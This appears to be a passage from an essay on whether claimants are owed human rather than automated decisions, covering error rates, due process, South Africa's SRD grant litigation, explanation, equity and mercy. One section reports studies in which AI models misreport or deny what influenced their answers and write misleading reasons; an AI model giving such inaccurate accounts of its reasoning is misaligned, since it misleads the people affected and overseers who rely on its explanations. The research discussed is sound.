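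The office could, however, learn something about its officials' accuracy without any machine. If two officials reach different answers on the same file, and the law allows only one answer, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Suppose the office gives the same 1,000 files to two officials separately and they disagree on 120. Together they made at least 120 mistakes, so their average error rate is at least 6 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges who were assigned cases at random. Other research they cite suggests that judges sometimes expect a run of similar decisions to end, as gamblers do, so that an applicant's chances depend on the cases just before hers. Software that applies a fixed rule gives identical files the same answer. This prevents an applicant from losing only because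 of which judge she drew, though the answer may still be wrong.

### How much accuracy is a claimant owed?

A state can nearly always buy more accuracy. The disability office could have three officials read every file, but it doesn't because of the cost. Governments thus accept some additional wrongful refusals to save money, and few people think they should never do so. This casts doubt on the premise that no benefit of human decisions is worth extra wrongs, because if saving money can justify a few, a more important benefit might too.

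American law has a test for how much protection against mistakes a person can demand, and it comes from a case about disability benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a state agency had decided from a questionnaire and medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. He could have a hearing later, but he claimed a constitutional right to one before the payments stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors:

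- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and that he would get back pay if he won later. It also found doctors' written reports fairly reliable, so an earlier hearing would prevent few mistakes, and the money for it might come from what other deserving claimants would receive. The Court judged the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and that, after the family lost their furniture, parents and children slept in one bed.

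On this test, an office has a good case for using a machine if it makes fewer mistakes than a person at the same cost. But the test was always likely to favour the more accurate decider. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the Court treated accuracy as the sole purpose of procedural protections. A defender of human decisions would say that the Court left out the question in dispute, which is whether human judgement has value apart from its accuracy.

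Even as an account of accuracy, the test is incomplete because it doesn't put a figure on the harm of a wrongful decision. If a hearing costs $300 and one hearing in 50 prevents a wrongful refusal, each refusal prevented costs $15,000. Whether that is too much depends on how bad a wrongful refusal is. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin addressed this problem in "Principle, Policy, Procedure" (1981) by distinguishing bare harm from moral harm. Bare harm is the loss itself, such as missing income or months in a cell. Moral harm is the further injury of suffering that loss unjustly. Two men who each lose $1,000 a month suffer the same bare harm, but if only one was entitled to the money, only he suffers moral harm, even if nobody ever discovers the mistake.

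Dworkin denied that people have a right to the most accurate procedure possible, a right that would oblige the state to spend without limit. He also denied that the state may simply add up costs and benefits, since that calculation ordinarily leaves out moral harm. He held that people have a right to procedures that give moral harm its proper weight, consistent with the weight it has elsewhere in the community's law. So a claimant can't demand the machine merely because it makes fewer mistakes, but she can demand that the office's reasons for not using it be important enough to justify the injustice of the extra mistakes. In the disability example, the machine costs no more than the officials, so expense can't be one of those reasons.

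### A better machine instead of a person

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq uses this way of thinking about error to argue against such a right. Of the four possible grounds he tests, accuracy might seem the easiest to turn into a right, since anyone can claim to be entitled to a correct decision.

Huq answers that American courts recognise no such personal entitlement, even in capital cases. They ask whether a process keeps mistakes acceptably rare over all cases. For tasks that both people and machines can do, he thinks the machine will often make fewer mistakes, so a right to accuracy counts against human decisions. If current machines can't do the task, as with a moral judgement, the complaint is that the state has used an unsuitable method. The Dane County result shows that "often" has to be checked for each tool, but it does not undermine his argument that accuracy supports whichever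 decider makes fewer mistakes.

He gives an example of the harm that preferring human decisions can do. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped it under pressure from residents and went back to having people decide where to look, and they found far fewer defective pipes. Households whose bad pipes stayed in the ground were in the same position as the 400 disability claimants.

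Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome happens, so that about 10 per cent of defendants with a 10 per cent score fail to appear. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality. Under this right, the state would owe a better check to Catherine Taylor, whom the housing check flagged in error. That is the right long-term remedy, but it would have done little for her immediate need for somewhere to live, and it took a person to discover the mistake.

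Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, defends Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He argues that people can correct an algorithm's bias mathematically, at least in principle, while an official's bias can be extremely hard to remove. He also expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions, and notes that eBay customers who have used the site's automated dispute tool are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Customer satisfaction is weak evidence of what a prisoner is owed, but his point about delay is stronger. Some claimants wait years for an official, and in Eldridge's time a wrongly refused worker waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing. A fast machine could shorten such waits even if it made just as many mistakes.

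### What an error rate leaves out

An error rate depends on what counts as a correct decision, and people may dispute that. In Eldridge's case, the legal test was whether a disabled worker could do any job that existed in "significant numbers" in his region or in several others. Two careful auditors could disagree about how many jobs count as significant. The same machine might make 600 mistakes under a strict reading and 1,100 under a generous one.

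*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) locates such disputes in three normative choices: whether to predict anything, which outcome to predict, and how to measure accuracy. Once someone has made those choices, whether the outcome in the data matches the intended one is a factual question. Most studies of risk scores, for instance, count rearrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes. *Judging facts, judging norms* notes that courts already use factual predictions about reoffending to make normative judgements about bail and sentencing, which no forecast can settle alone.

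The argument for the machine applies only to decisions with a settled standard, but this limit gives no advantage to officials. If nobody can say what the right answer is, there is no way to show that officials find it more often. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal. If so, the reason for having human judges would have to come from another of its goals.

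A second doubt is that a machine's mistakes can come all at once. Officials tend to go wrong in different ways, while a fault in a program affects every similar claim. A machine might make 300 mistakes a year in nine years out of ten and 3,300 in the tenth, after a bad update. Its average would still be 600 a year, well below the officials' 900. But if the appeals office can handle only 1,000 cases a year, 2,300 people would wait without money in the bad year, and each mistake would do more damage than usual. A shared fault is easier to correct, though, than 900 scattered misjudgements that nobody may ever trace, because an engineer can fix the program and list everyone it affected.

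Shared mistakes also make a second look less useful. A claimant whom one official refuses may persuade another. In Eldridge's time, about three-quarters of successful challenges succeeded at the first reconsideration, which different people usually handled, though claimants could also add new evidence. Running the same file through the same program again would repeat the refusal. The office would do better to send the machine's refusals to an official, who would catch the 100 mistakes that only the machine makes, leaving 500 uncorrected. This is a reason to keep some people, but only because they improve outcomes, and a second program with different faults might improve them as much.

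Finally, an error rate counts every mistake as one. Drop the assumption that all the mistakes in the disability office are wrongful refusals, and suppose they divide like this:

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officials** | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| **Machine** | 550 | 50 | 600 |

The machine is more accurate, yet it refuses 50 more people who qualify, so in this case the premise that it causes fewer grave wrongs to claimants is false. If a wrongful refusal is more than seven times as bad as a wrongful payment, the officials do better overall. Criminal law has long treated convicting an innocent person as far worse than acquitting a guilty one. Similarly, the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues lets the user decide how heavily to count needless bail against a missed risk.

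An office could respond by setting the machine to pay more of the doubtful claims. It would first have to decide how many wrongful payments it would accept to avoid one wrongful refusal, a number officials seldom have to state. When officials decide claims themselves, they may use a weighting that nobody would defend. Albright, an economist, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the risk predictions had not changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the harm a mistake could do to the judge, who could share the blame for it. If so, judges had been jailing some defendants partly to protect their own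 reputations.

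## Being heard and given reasons

The U.S. Supreme Court refused Eldridge an earlier hearing partly because it would have prevented few mistakes. Some lawyers and philosophers think an agency can owe someone a hearing even if it would prevent no mistakes, simply because the agency is about to do something serious to him and he has something to say about it. If they are right, and only a person can give a hearing, then claimants lose something when a machine decides, however accurate it is.

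### Mashaw and Tribe

"Due process" is the American constitutional guarantee that government will follow fair procedures before taking away someone's life, liberty or property. Jerry Mashaw had criticised the Court for treating accuracy as the sole purpose of procedure. In *Administrative Due Process: The Quest for a Dignitary Theory* (1981), he explored the alternative idea that we should judge a procedure by its effects on the people who go through it as well as by whether it produces rational results. The values he discussed include equality, privacy, participation, and whether people can understand the procedure that governs them.

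Such a theory has to distinguish affronts to dignity from other things people dislike about public offices, such as queues and long forms. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, gave the best-known reason for including participation. In *American Constitutional Law* (1978), he separated the right to be heard and told why from any right to a different outcome. He wrote that "to be a person, rather than a thing, is at least to be consulted" about what others do with one. By this reasoning, a council that wants to move a family out of their home should talk to them first.

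Mashaw and Tribe were not writing about machines. To turn their view into an argument for human deciders, one has to add something about what hearing involves:

1. Before the state makes a serious decision about someone, it owes her a chance to speak to whoever decides, even if nothing she says will change the result.
2. She has that chance only if the decider hears her, and does not merely receive her words.
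3. Only a person can hear.
4. So there is a reason not to leave serious decisions about people wholly to a machine.

Mashaw and Tribe support the first premise, and the second seems hard to deny. Most of the difficulty is in the third, which nobody needed to defend when only people could make these decisions.

### When a hearing could not have changed the result

Suppose a man's income last year was $900 over the limit for a heating allowance. He agrees that the records are right, and the rule has no exceptions. He wants to tell the office that he spent far more than $900 on his wife's last illness. A hearing can't get him the allowance, so if the office wrongs him by refusing to listen, the reason can't be that its refusal leads to a worse decision.

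Courts have sometimes recognised a wrong of this kind. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), Chicago schools had suspended two pupils without a proper hearing, one for apparently smoking marijuana and the other for wearing an earring. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the pupils could recover damages for the missing hearing even if they had deserved their suspensions. But it limited those damages to one dollar unless they could prove actual injury, which suggests that the justices thought the wrong was real but didn't know how to put a value on it.

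The UK Supreme Court went further in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013). It held that a prisoner's chances of release do not determine whether fairness requires an oral hearing, because he also has a legitimate interest in taking part in a decision with important implications for him. But the court applied this to prisoners with something useful to contribute. The man with the extra $900 has nothing to contribute to a decision about his income, so *Osborn* gives him less support than it first seems to.

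His case also has two versions. In one, the official listens with an open mind and would pay him if he showed that the records were wrong, but he has no such evidence. In the other, the official has already signed the refusal and lets him talk for ten minutes out of politeness. The result is the same, yet most people would call the second hearing a sham. So part of what matters in a hearing is that the decider is responsive, meaning that relevant information from him would have changed the result. A machine can be responsive in this sense. If it would have paid him on receiving a corrected payslip, he had the same real chance as with the open-minded official.

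At the human hearing, though, somebody with power over him also learns what happened to his wife. A machine could store his account, and even use it in the decision, without anyone learning anything. If "hear" means this kind of acknowledgement, the third premise is true of any machine without a mind. But then the first premise is harder to accept, because it now means that the state owes it to him that an official knows about his troubles, even when that knowledge has no bearing on his claim. He might prefer not to tell a stranger. And if he does want someone to know, a caseworker with no say in the decision could listen.

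A defender of human hearings could reply that acknowledgement means more from someone with authority over the result. This is plausible for a prisoner who wants the parole board itself to know how he has changed. It is less plausible for the heating allowance, where the official has no more power to help than the caseworker. So the argument works best when the decision depends partly on judging a person's account of himself, and in those cases a responsive hearing would matter anyway.

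### The funeral money

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows what can happen when applicants have no real chance to speak. The government introduced it in May 2020 for adults with little or no income, and it is now worth R370 (about US$23) a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants' bank accounts monthly to see whether they have received more than R624.

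Two lawyers from the Centre for Applied Legal Studies give an example in the Daily Maverick. An unemployed woman's aunt dies, and relatives pay money into her account for the funeral. She spends it on the funeral, then applies for the grant to feed her household. The automated check finds the deposits and rejects her application, and she has no chance to explain what the money was for.

In January 2025, a High Court judge in Pretoria held that several of the grant's rules were unconstitutional. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, found that the bank check counted every deposit as income, whatever its purpose. Applicants had to state on the online form how much money they had received, including gifts, but could not add anything the form did not require. They could appeal, but a regulation barred any evidence they had not given SASSA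 with the original application.

Formally, people decided these appeals, because the regulations required the minister to appoint members to an independent tribunal. So a person could have decided the appeal of the woman with the funeral money without hearing her. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations that brought the case put the rejection rate for appeals at 99 per cent. That figure alone doesn't prove that the appeals deserved to succeed, but tribunal members who see only the original application have little reason to reach a different result.

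Twala held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, so a collection for a funeral does not count. He struck down the bank and database checks, required SASSA to accept applications at its offices, and allowed new evidence on appeal. The government had already conceded that it should widen the appeal process, but Twala thought this would not be enough because applicants would wait too long between applying and appealing. Unlike Eldridge's benefits, the South African grant is for people who may not know where their next meal will come from.

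The order does not require a person to decide any application. Twala called the "fully automated" bank check unfair and unreasonable, but his main objections were that it excluded people who qualified and that the government kept using it to save money. A human clerk who followed the same rule would have rejected the same woman. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the case is a reason for great caution with automated decisions, but that they are not inherently unlawful.

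The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that counsel for SASSA and the Department of Social Development warned of "administrative paralysis" if people had to replace the automated process. He said the system held about 15 million people, and that anyone wrongly excluded because of outdated information could appeal. One judge asked why applicants who could not afford a phone could not get help at SASSA's offices. The court reserved judgment. According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, the department later told Parliament it was still waiting for the ruling and could not finalise plans for permanent income support.

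The warning about paralysis is reasonable if an official would have to decide every case. Spending ten minutes a month on each of 15 million people would require nearly 17,000 officials, each working 150 hours a month. But if officials spoke only to people who disputed a result, and one in 20 did, about 830 officials would be enough. Most of those conversations might be unnecessary if the form asked what each large deposit was for and the software could act on the answer.

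An automated system can therefore meet the duty to let someone speak, provided she can say what she thinks is relevant before the decision harms her and the system can change the result because of what she says. Some applicants, including those who have no phone or cannot read the form, need a person to help them explain their case. That person can help them apply without deciding whether they qualify.

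### Giving the case proper consideration

A claimant can speak for an hour to an official who ignores everything she says. In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), the philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make decisions about others owe them duties of consideration. These duties require a decision-maker to have good grounds for what she believes about the case and to decide for the right sort of reasons.

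Suppose the disability office buys a program that relies heavily on claimants' postcodes, although nobody in the office knows this. Valid claims are rarer in some districts, and the program is right more often than the officials were. It refuses a man from one of these districts who can work and so does not qualify. He has lost nothing he was entitled to, but the office cannot say that it refused him because he can work. Grant and colleagues think such failures weigh heavily against opaque systems, whose route to an output even experts cannot follow. Their argument seems to apply to this man even though the decision was correct, so it gives the kind of reason needed to support the judgement about automated government.

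An official who refused him because of his postcode would have failed him in the same way, though, so the reason isn't specific to machines. A program would avoid the fault if it applied the legal test to his medical records and officials could inspect it to confirm this. The duty to consider him falls on the people who choose and run the program. They could meet at least part of it by finding out what the program relies on before they let it decide anything, without reading every file themselves.

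A system can also be easy to understand and still give a case no proper consideration. Anybody could follow the South African bank check, which added up the deposits and compared the total with R624. But it left out the purpose of each payment, which was what mattered for the woman with the funeral money. Twala noted that SASSA had described the check as a blunt instrument in its own reports.

The database checks were no better. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that 2.1 million early applications failed because the applicant's name appeared on the unemployment insurance database. SASSA later said that up to 85 per cent of these rejections, or nearly 1.8 million, may have been wrong. Twala found it incomprehensible that the government kept using databases it knew were inaccurate. The officials who kept the checks failed to consider those applicants properly, and better software would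 have helped only if they had been willing to use it.

If consideration means attention from a mind, so that no program can give it, then the demand for consideration is again a demand for acknowledgement and faces the same difficulty. A claimant can reasonably expect her illness to affect the decision for the right reason. It is less clear that she can also expect an official to have thought about it, if those thoughts would add nothing to how the office treats her claim.

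### Explaining the decision

The woman with the funeral money might have been told, accurately, that her account showed deposits above the limit. This would have done her little good, because she had no way to respond. But an applicant who can respond and doesn't know why SASSA rejected her may spend her appeal explaining the wrong deposit.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) explains this connection. She bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to others and pursue them within an institution. People need explanations beforehand to plan, for instance by having relatives pay the undertaker directly, and afterwards to contest mistakes and hold someone to account. For Vredenburgh, an adequate explanation covers both how the institution's rules led to the decision and what is supposed to justify those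 rules.

Software can often do the first part better than an official. A program that follows written rules can list the three deposits that took someone over R624, with their dates, when it rejects her. A complicated statistical model is harder to explain, which is a reason to use a simpler one or to build better tools for examining it. The people who made the rules have to justify them, but they can do so once for everyone. Neither part requires a person to decide each case. The philosopher John Tasioulas also distinguishes explaining how a system produced an output from justifying the decision, although he is concerned with who can answer for the decision.

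Seth Lazar, another philosopher, thinks the claimant is not the only person owed an explanation. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he argues that citizens must be able to work out whether those with power over them use it legitimately and with proper authority. This is possible only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions, including the computational tools they use. A voter who has never applied for a grant has reason to want to know how often the bank check goes wrong, even if a rejected applicant might not care about errors in other people's cases.

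The South African case shows roughly what such an explanation would contain. Twala quoted an earlier Constitutional Court judgment on water policy, which said that a government must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. He repeatedly found that the government had not reasonably explained why it treated this grant differently from others. Government lawyers or ministers have to give this kind of explanation, because they are explaining their own use of power. But they have to explain only the system and the decision to adopt it, so this duty too leaves them free to automate individual cases if they can explain the system they use.

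### A machine that asks questions

When Mashaw and Tribe wrote, a computer could at most record a claimant's answers to fixed questions. A language model can now ask the woman why her account received R4,000 in one week and, when she tells it about the funeral, request a copy of the death notice and ask whether any money is left. It can then write her a letter that gives its decision and responds to each point she made. If hearing means responding properly to what someone says, the premise that only a person can hear looks false, or at best true only of less capable machines.

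The reply with the most evidence is that a model can write convincing reasons in the letter that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers call stated reasons faithful if they match what produced the answer. Researchers can test this by changing something in a question and checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether AI models mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model had mentioned it while working through the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

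Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced the computation inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. That method is correct and does give 95, but it isn't how the model had done the sum.

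The results from 2026 are mixed. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, William Walden repeated the experiment with hints but also asked models directly about them. The models often denied using hints that had demonstrably affected their answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, Harry Mayne and colleagues found that reading a model's explanation made it easier to predict what the same model would say about a slightly different case. This held for a range of recent models, though they judged between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations to be seriously misleading.

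The harm a misleading refusal letter does to a claimant depends on what the letter is for. Suppose a model refuses a disability claim because of the way the claimant writes, but the letter gives weak medical evidence as the reason. She pays for another doctor's report, applies again, and loses again. The explanation has made her less able to advance her own interests, which is the failure Vredenburgh's account would predict. If 10 per cent of explanations misled people like this, an office that refused 5,000 claims a year would mislead 500 claimants a year.

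What went on inside the model matters much less when a clear rule settles the claim. If the letter gives her income as R700 and the limit as R624, she can check both figures, and they justify the refusal however the model arrived at it. An office could also have the model extract the facts and let ordinary software apply the rule, so that the letter would report the actual calculation. This would not help with a decision that calls for an overall assessment of someone's character or prospects, where many reasons could support the same result and a reader can't easily tell which made the difference.

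### Officials misreport their reasons too

The evidence about models would favour human deciders only if people were better at reporting the reasons for their decisions, which psychologists have long doubted. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Much like Walden's models, the shoppers never mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

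In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. Most people did not notice the switch, and many explained why they had chosen the face they were given.

An official who has to write reasons for deciding a claim may think more carefully than a shopper choosing stockings, but legal decisions show signs of the same problem. For a study published in 2003, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami observed bail hearings in two London courts. English law required magistrates to consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence and the defendant's ties to the community. Dhami found that she could predict most of their decisions with a simple rule that looked mainly at what the prosecution had asked for and what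 the police or an earlier court had done. This makes it doubtful that a defendant could learn from a magistrate's stated reasons what had decided his case. It doesn't prove that the magistrates ignored the other factors, because prosecutors may have considered them before making their requests.

These experiments don't show whether officials or models are less reliable, since nobody gave both the same files and compared their explanations with the causes of their decisions. An office could test its model fairly easily by running 1,000 files twice, changing only the claimant's name, and counting how many results changed without the letter mentioning the name. This test is much harder to run on an official, who might remember the first file. Until someone compares them, unfaithful explanations are a reason to be careful with both officials and models, and don't support a general preference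 for officials.

Huq rejects participation and reason-giving as general grounds for a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, he treats human minds as opaque, like machines. Existing practice partly supports his doubts about reason-giving. American juries usually convict people without giving reasons, yet most people still think the defendant has had a trial. One could answer that the defendant was at least able to address the jurors, but then the value lies in being heard rather than in being given reasons.

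Huq also argues that human and machine decisions differ more in when people are involved than in whether they are. People choose the data that a program learns from, the result it predicts and the threshold at which it refuses a claim, so a machine's decision always depends on human judgement. But they make those choices before they know anything about a particular claimant. SASSA's officials, for example, decided to count every deposit as income without knowing why any particular claimant had received money.

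A hearing is most useful here because it lets a claimant raise something the system's designers did not think of, while it can still affect the decision. A model that can ask her about an unexpected deposit provides much of this benefit, but it can act on her answer only if its rules allow that. If they don't, someone has to be able to change the rule or make an exception, and an official without that power can do no more for her than the model can.

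## Judging the particular case: discretion, equity and mercy

An official who can make exceptions or choose among permitted outcomes can do more for a claimant than listen. The official may use that freedom to exercise individualised judgement, equity or mercy, which arguments about automation often fail to distinguish.

Individualised judgement means assessing a person instead of a class he belongs to. Most people with a certain spinal injury can do desk work, but an official who reads that one man can't sit for more than ten minutes pays him disability benefit. Equity means correcting a rule where its general wording fails. An office might refuse claims made more than 30 days after someone stops work, because evidence goes stale. If a woman fell into a coma the day she stopped work and woke six weeks later, and her hospital records are complete, an official who accepts her late claim is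 acting equitably. Mercy means treating someone less harshly than justice permits. A man knowingly claimed $2,000 he wasn't entitled to, and the office may recover all of it. He has no excuse, but the official writes off the debt because he is dying.

The man with the injured spine and the woman in the coma get what they should already have got, while the dying man gets something he had no claim to. The Roman philosopher Seneca made this distinction in a passage included in a reading packet by Merlin (2023). He told rulers to search out the truth and side with innocence, but added that this concerns "justice, not mercy".

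If individualised judgement and equity aim at the correct decision, a machine that did them better than officials would decide more accurately. They give a reason to have human deciders only if something about how a person judges matters apart from the result.

### Judged by other people's behaviour

A risk score describes what other people did. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, sets out how a court reasons from their behaviour to the defendant's. Suppose he has two earlier arrests, and 30 per cent of the people in the database with two earlier arrests were arrested again. The inference is that the court should be about 30 per cent confident that he will be too. The first such tool, which Chicago parole boards used in the 1930s, sorted prisoners into nine groups by factors such as marital status and work history, and gave the boards each group's rearrest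 rate. Newer tools use far more data, but they make the same kind of inference, and would still do so if their biases were removed. Some critics say this inference makes it a "crime to belong to a reference class".

These critics appeal to a right to be treated as an individual, and Jorgensen tries to work out what that right requires. It can't just require a tailored decision, because statistics can tailor decisions more closely than people do. A program with 200 variables can distinguish between offenders whom a sentencing guideline puts in the same category. The right might instead require the state to presume each citizen law-abiding until his own conduct shows otherwise. That would explain why it is wrong to search a man because of his neighbours' crimes, but not why it is wrong to use a risk score to sentence him, since by then a court has convicted him and he has lost the benefit of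 the presumption.

Jorgensen argues that the right protects a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. The state may not use some people's wrongdoing to justify imposing extra burdens on others. It may in principle use predictions if people can find out which facts count against them and can act to avoid those facts. Any burdens people cannot avoid must also be fairly shared or outweighed by benefits to the same people. She thinks these conditions rule out the most common uses of risk scores in bail and in policing street crime, but might allow similar tools against white-collar crime.

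Many existing tools would fail Jorgensen's test. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026), the facts that can raise a person's score include crimes by relatives, experiences of domestic violence and parental neglect, which no child chooses. But a judge who detained a man because his brothers were criminals would also fail the test, while a program that counted only the man's own missed court dates might pass. Her conditions restrict what a decision may be based on, but they don't require a person to make it.

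Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* builds on Jorgensen's work and argues that making the tools fairer or more accurate cannot solve the problem, because punishing people on the basis of predictions conflicts with negative retributivism, the view that the state may never punish anyone more than they deserve. If Sabera is right, judges have also been at fault for a long time, since almost every decision in criminal justice calls for a prediction about whether someone will flee, reoffend or cope with release, as Geddes observes in *The Death of the Legal Subject*. If the tools were removed, judges would still make the same predictions from memory.

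Jorgensen also argues that to harm someone deliberately, one should be highly confident that it is right, and that this confidence should be resilient, meaning that new information would be unlikely to lower it much. The point applies outside criminal law. Suppose a program has a claimant's age, diagnosis and job history, and estimates a 90 per cent chance that she can work. A letter from her last employer, describing how often she collapsed, might lower this to 40 per cent. An official who has read the letter, two medical reports and the results of a trial week at work may also be 90 per cent sure, but there is little left to learn that would change the official's mind, so only the official is in a position to refuse her claim.

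Jorgensen thinks statistical evidence alone can't be resilient enough to justify harming someone. That is a strong argument for collecting more evidence about the claimant before refusing her. But once the office has that evidence, a program that can read the letter and the reports may be as well placed as the official to judge her case.

### Does anyone judge without generalising?

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. If he is right, this reason for human deciders does not depend on how well machines predict, because individual justice rules out predicting from earlier cases.

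The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer had already raised the main difficulty for this position in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that all judgement generalises, including judgement that looks entirely individual. Suppose an official decides that a claimant can't type because her finger joints are badly swollen. The official has looked at this woman's hands, but could reach that conclusion only because she knows, or a doctor has told her, how such hands usually work. Similarly, a court that believes an eyewitness relies on how often people see correctly in that sort of light.

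Huq reaches a similar conclusion about the law. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, he treats the lack of individual consideration as an objection to a machine's method, to be answered with a better method rather than a human decider.

The disability office example shows how much this reply achieves. The people with the strongest case against generalisation by machine seem to be the 100 whose claims officials would have decided correctly and the machine gets wrong. Suppose one of them has mild-looking scans but takes a drug that puts him to sleep twice a day. The machine gave the scans the weight they deserve in most claims, so he can fairly say that it treated him as typical when he wasn't. But the 400 whose claims only the machine gets right may include a woman of 24 whom an official would have refused because young people with back pain usually recover, and she could make the same complaint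 about the official.

If claimants object that a generalisation failed in their case, they are complaining about a mistake, and four times as many people have that complaint against the officials as against the machine. If they object to being judged by generalisations at all, then the 9,000 claimants whom the officials and the machine would both judge correctly have the same complaint, whoever decides. Binns's argument needs this second complaint, but Schauer's argument makes it very hard to sustain, because every available decision-maker would have to generalise.

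Part of the original worry survives, though, because only some generalisations concern the condition that entitles the woman to benefit. "People with joints this swollen can't type" does, but "people from this postcode usually make bad claims" doesn't, even if it predicts equally well. Like the man whom the office refused because of his postcode, she could reasonably object to losing her claim because of where she lives, whether a program or an official relied on that generalisation. Schauer's argument shows that she needs a better description of her objection than "I was not treated as an individual", but not that she is wrong to object.

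People may also be better at noticing that a case is unusual. An official who has never come across the sleeping drug can call the doctor, whereas a statistical model with no entry for side effects will score the man as if he took nothing. A language model that reads the whole file may notice the drug. How often it does so affects the accuracy of its decisions, and an office can test this.

### When the rule is wrong for the case

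Aristotle gave the classic account of equity in Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, he wrote, but some matters cannot be covered correctly in general terms, so the lawmaker goes by what is true in most cases. He attributed the resulting errors to the subject matter, not to the lawmaker. When applying the general wording to a case would be a mistake, Aristotle thought it right to correct the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have decided had he been there. He compared this to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

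On this account, equity requires someone to know what a rule is for, recognise that a case falls outside that purpose, and have the authority to depart from the rule. Many lawyers assume that a person will do this. *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, a study of European policy on human oversight, describes the law as relying on the decision-maker's discretion to supply proportionality and common sense and to prevent gross miscarriages of justice. Software that applies a written deadline has no such discretion, so it will refuse the woman who was in a coma unless its designers allowed for cases like hers.

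By contrast, an office could tell a language model that the deadline exists to keep evidence fresh, show it the hospital records, and ask whether that reason applies. Nothing in Aristotle's account implies that a machine couldn't do this. The office may still hesitate to give the model authority to decide, with good reason, but most of the reasons for hesitating also apply to officials.

Suppose 200 people a year miss the deadline, and 20 of them have a reason that the lawmaker would have accepted. A rule without exceptions wrongly refuses those 20. Officials with discretion might accept 18 of the 20, but also 27 of the other 180, because some people without a good reason tell a moving story. They would then make 29 mistakes instead of 20, but only two would be wrongful refusals. Discretion is worth having in this case if a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful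 acceptance. If the officials were careless enough, it would not be. The same calculation applies to a model with discretion. Equity is therefore a reason to let either a person or a model depart from the rules, and the choice between them depends on which does it better.

### Could a machine be merciful?

Mercy looks like a better candidate for something only people can provide, because it does not aim at a correct answer that a machine might find more often. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, make exactly this case. They think there is a reason to keep some decisions human even if machines come to produce better results in every way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

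1. A humane legal system needs mercy.
2. Mercy is easier to find in a judge who could one day stand where the defendant stands (the condition they call role-reversibility).
3. Mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate".
4. So a humane legal system needs human judges.

The argument relies mostly on its third line, which is a very strong claim. Whether that claim is true depends on what counts as automating mercy.

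Showing mercy might mean producing its results, such as shorter sentences and cancelled debts, which a machine could certainly do. A crude program could halve one sentence in fifty at random, and a better one could learn from a century of pardons which prisoners governors tend to spare. Probably no rule fully captures why a governor pardons one prisoner and not another, but that isn't an obstacle in principle, because a model can learn from examples without anyone writing the rule down.

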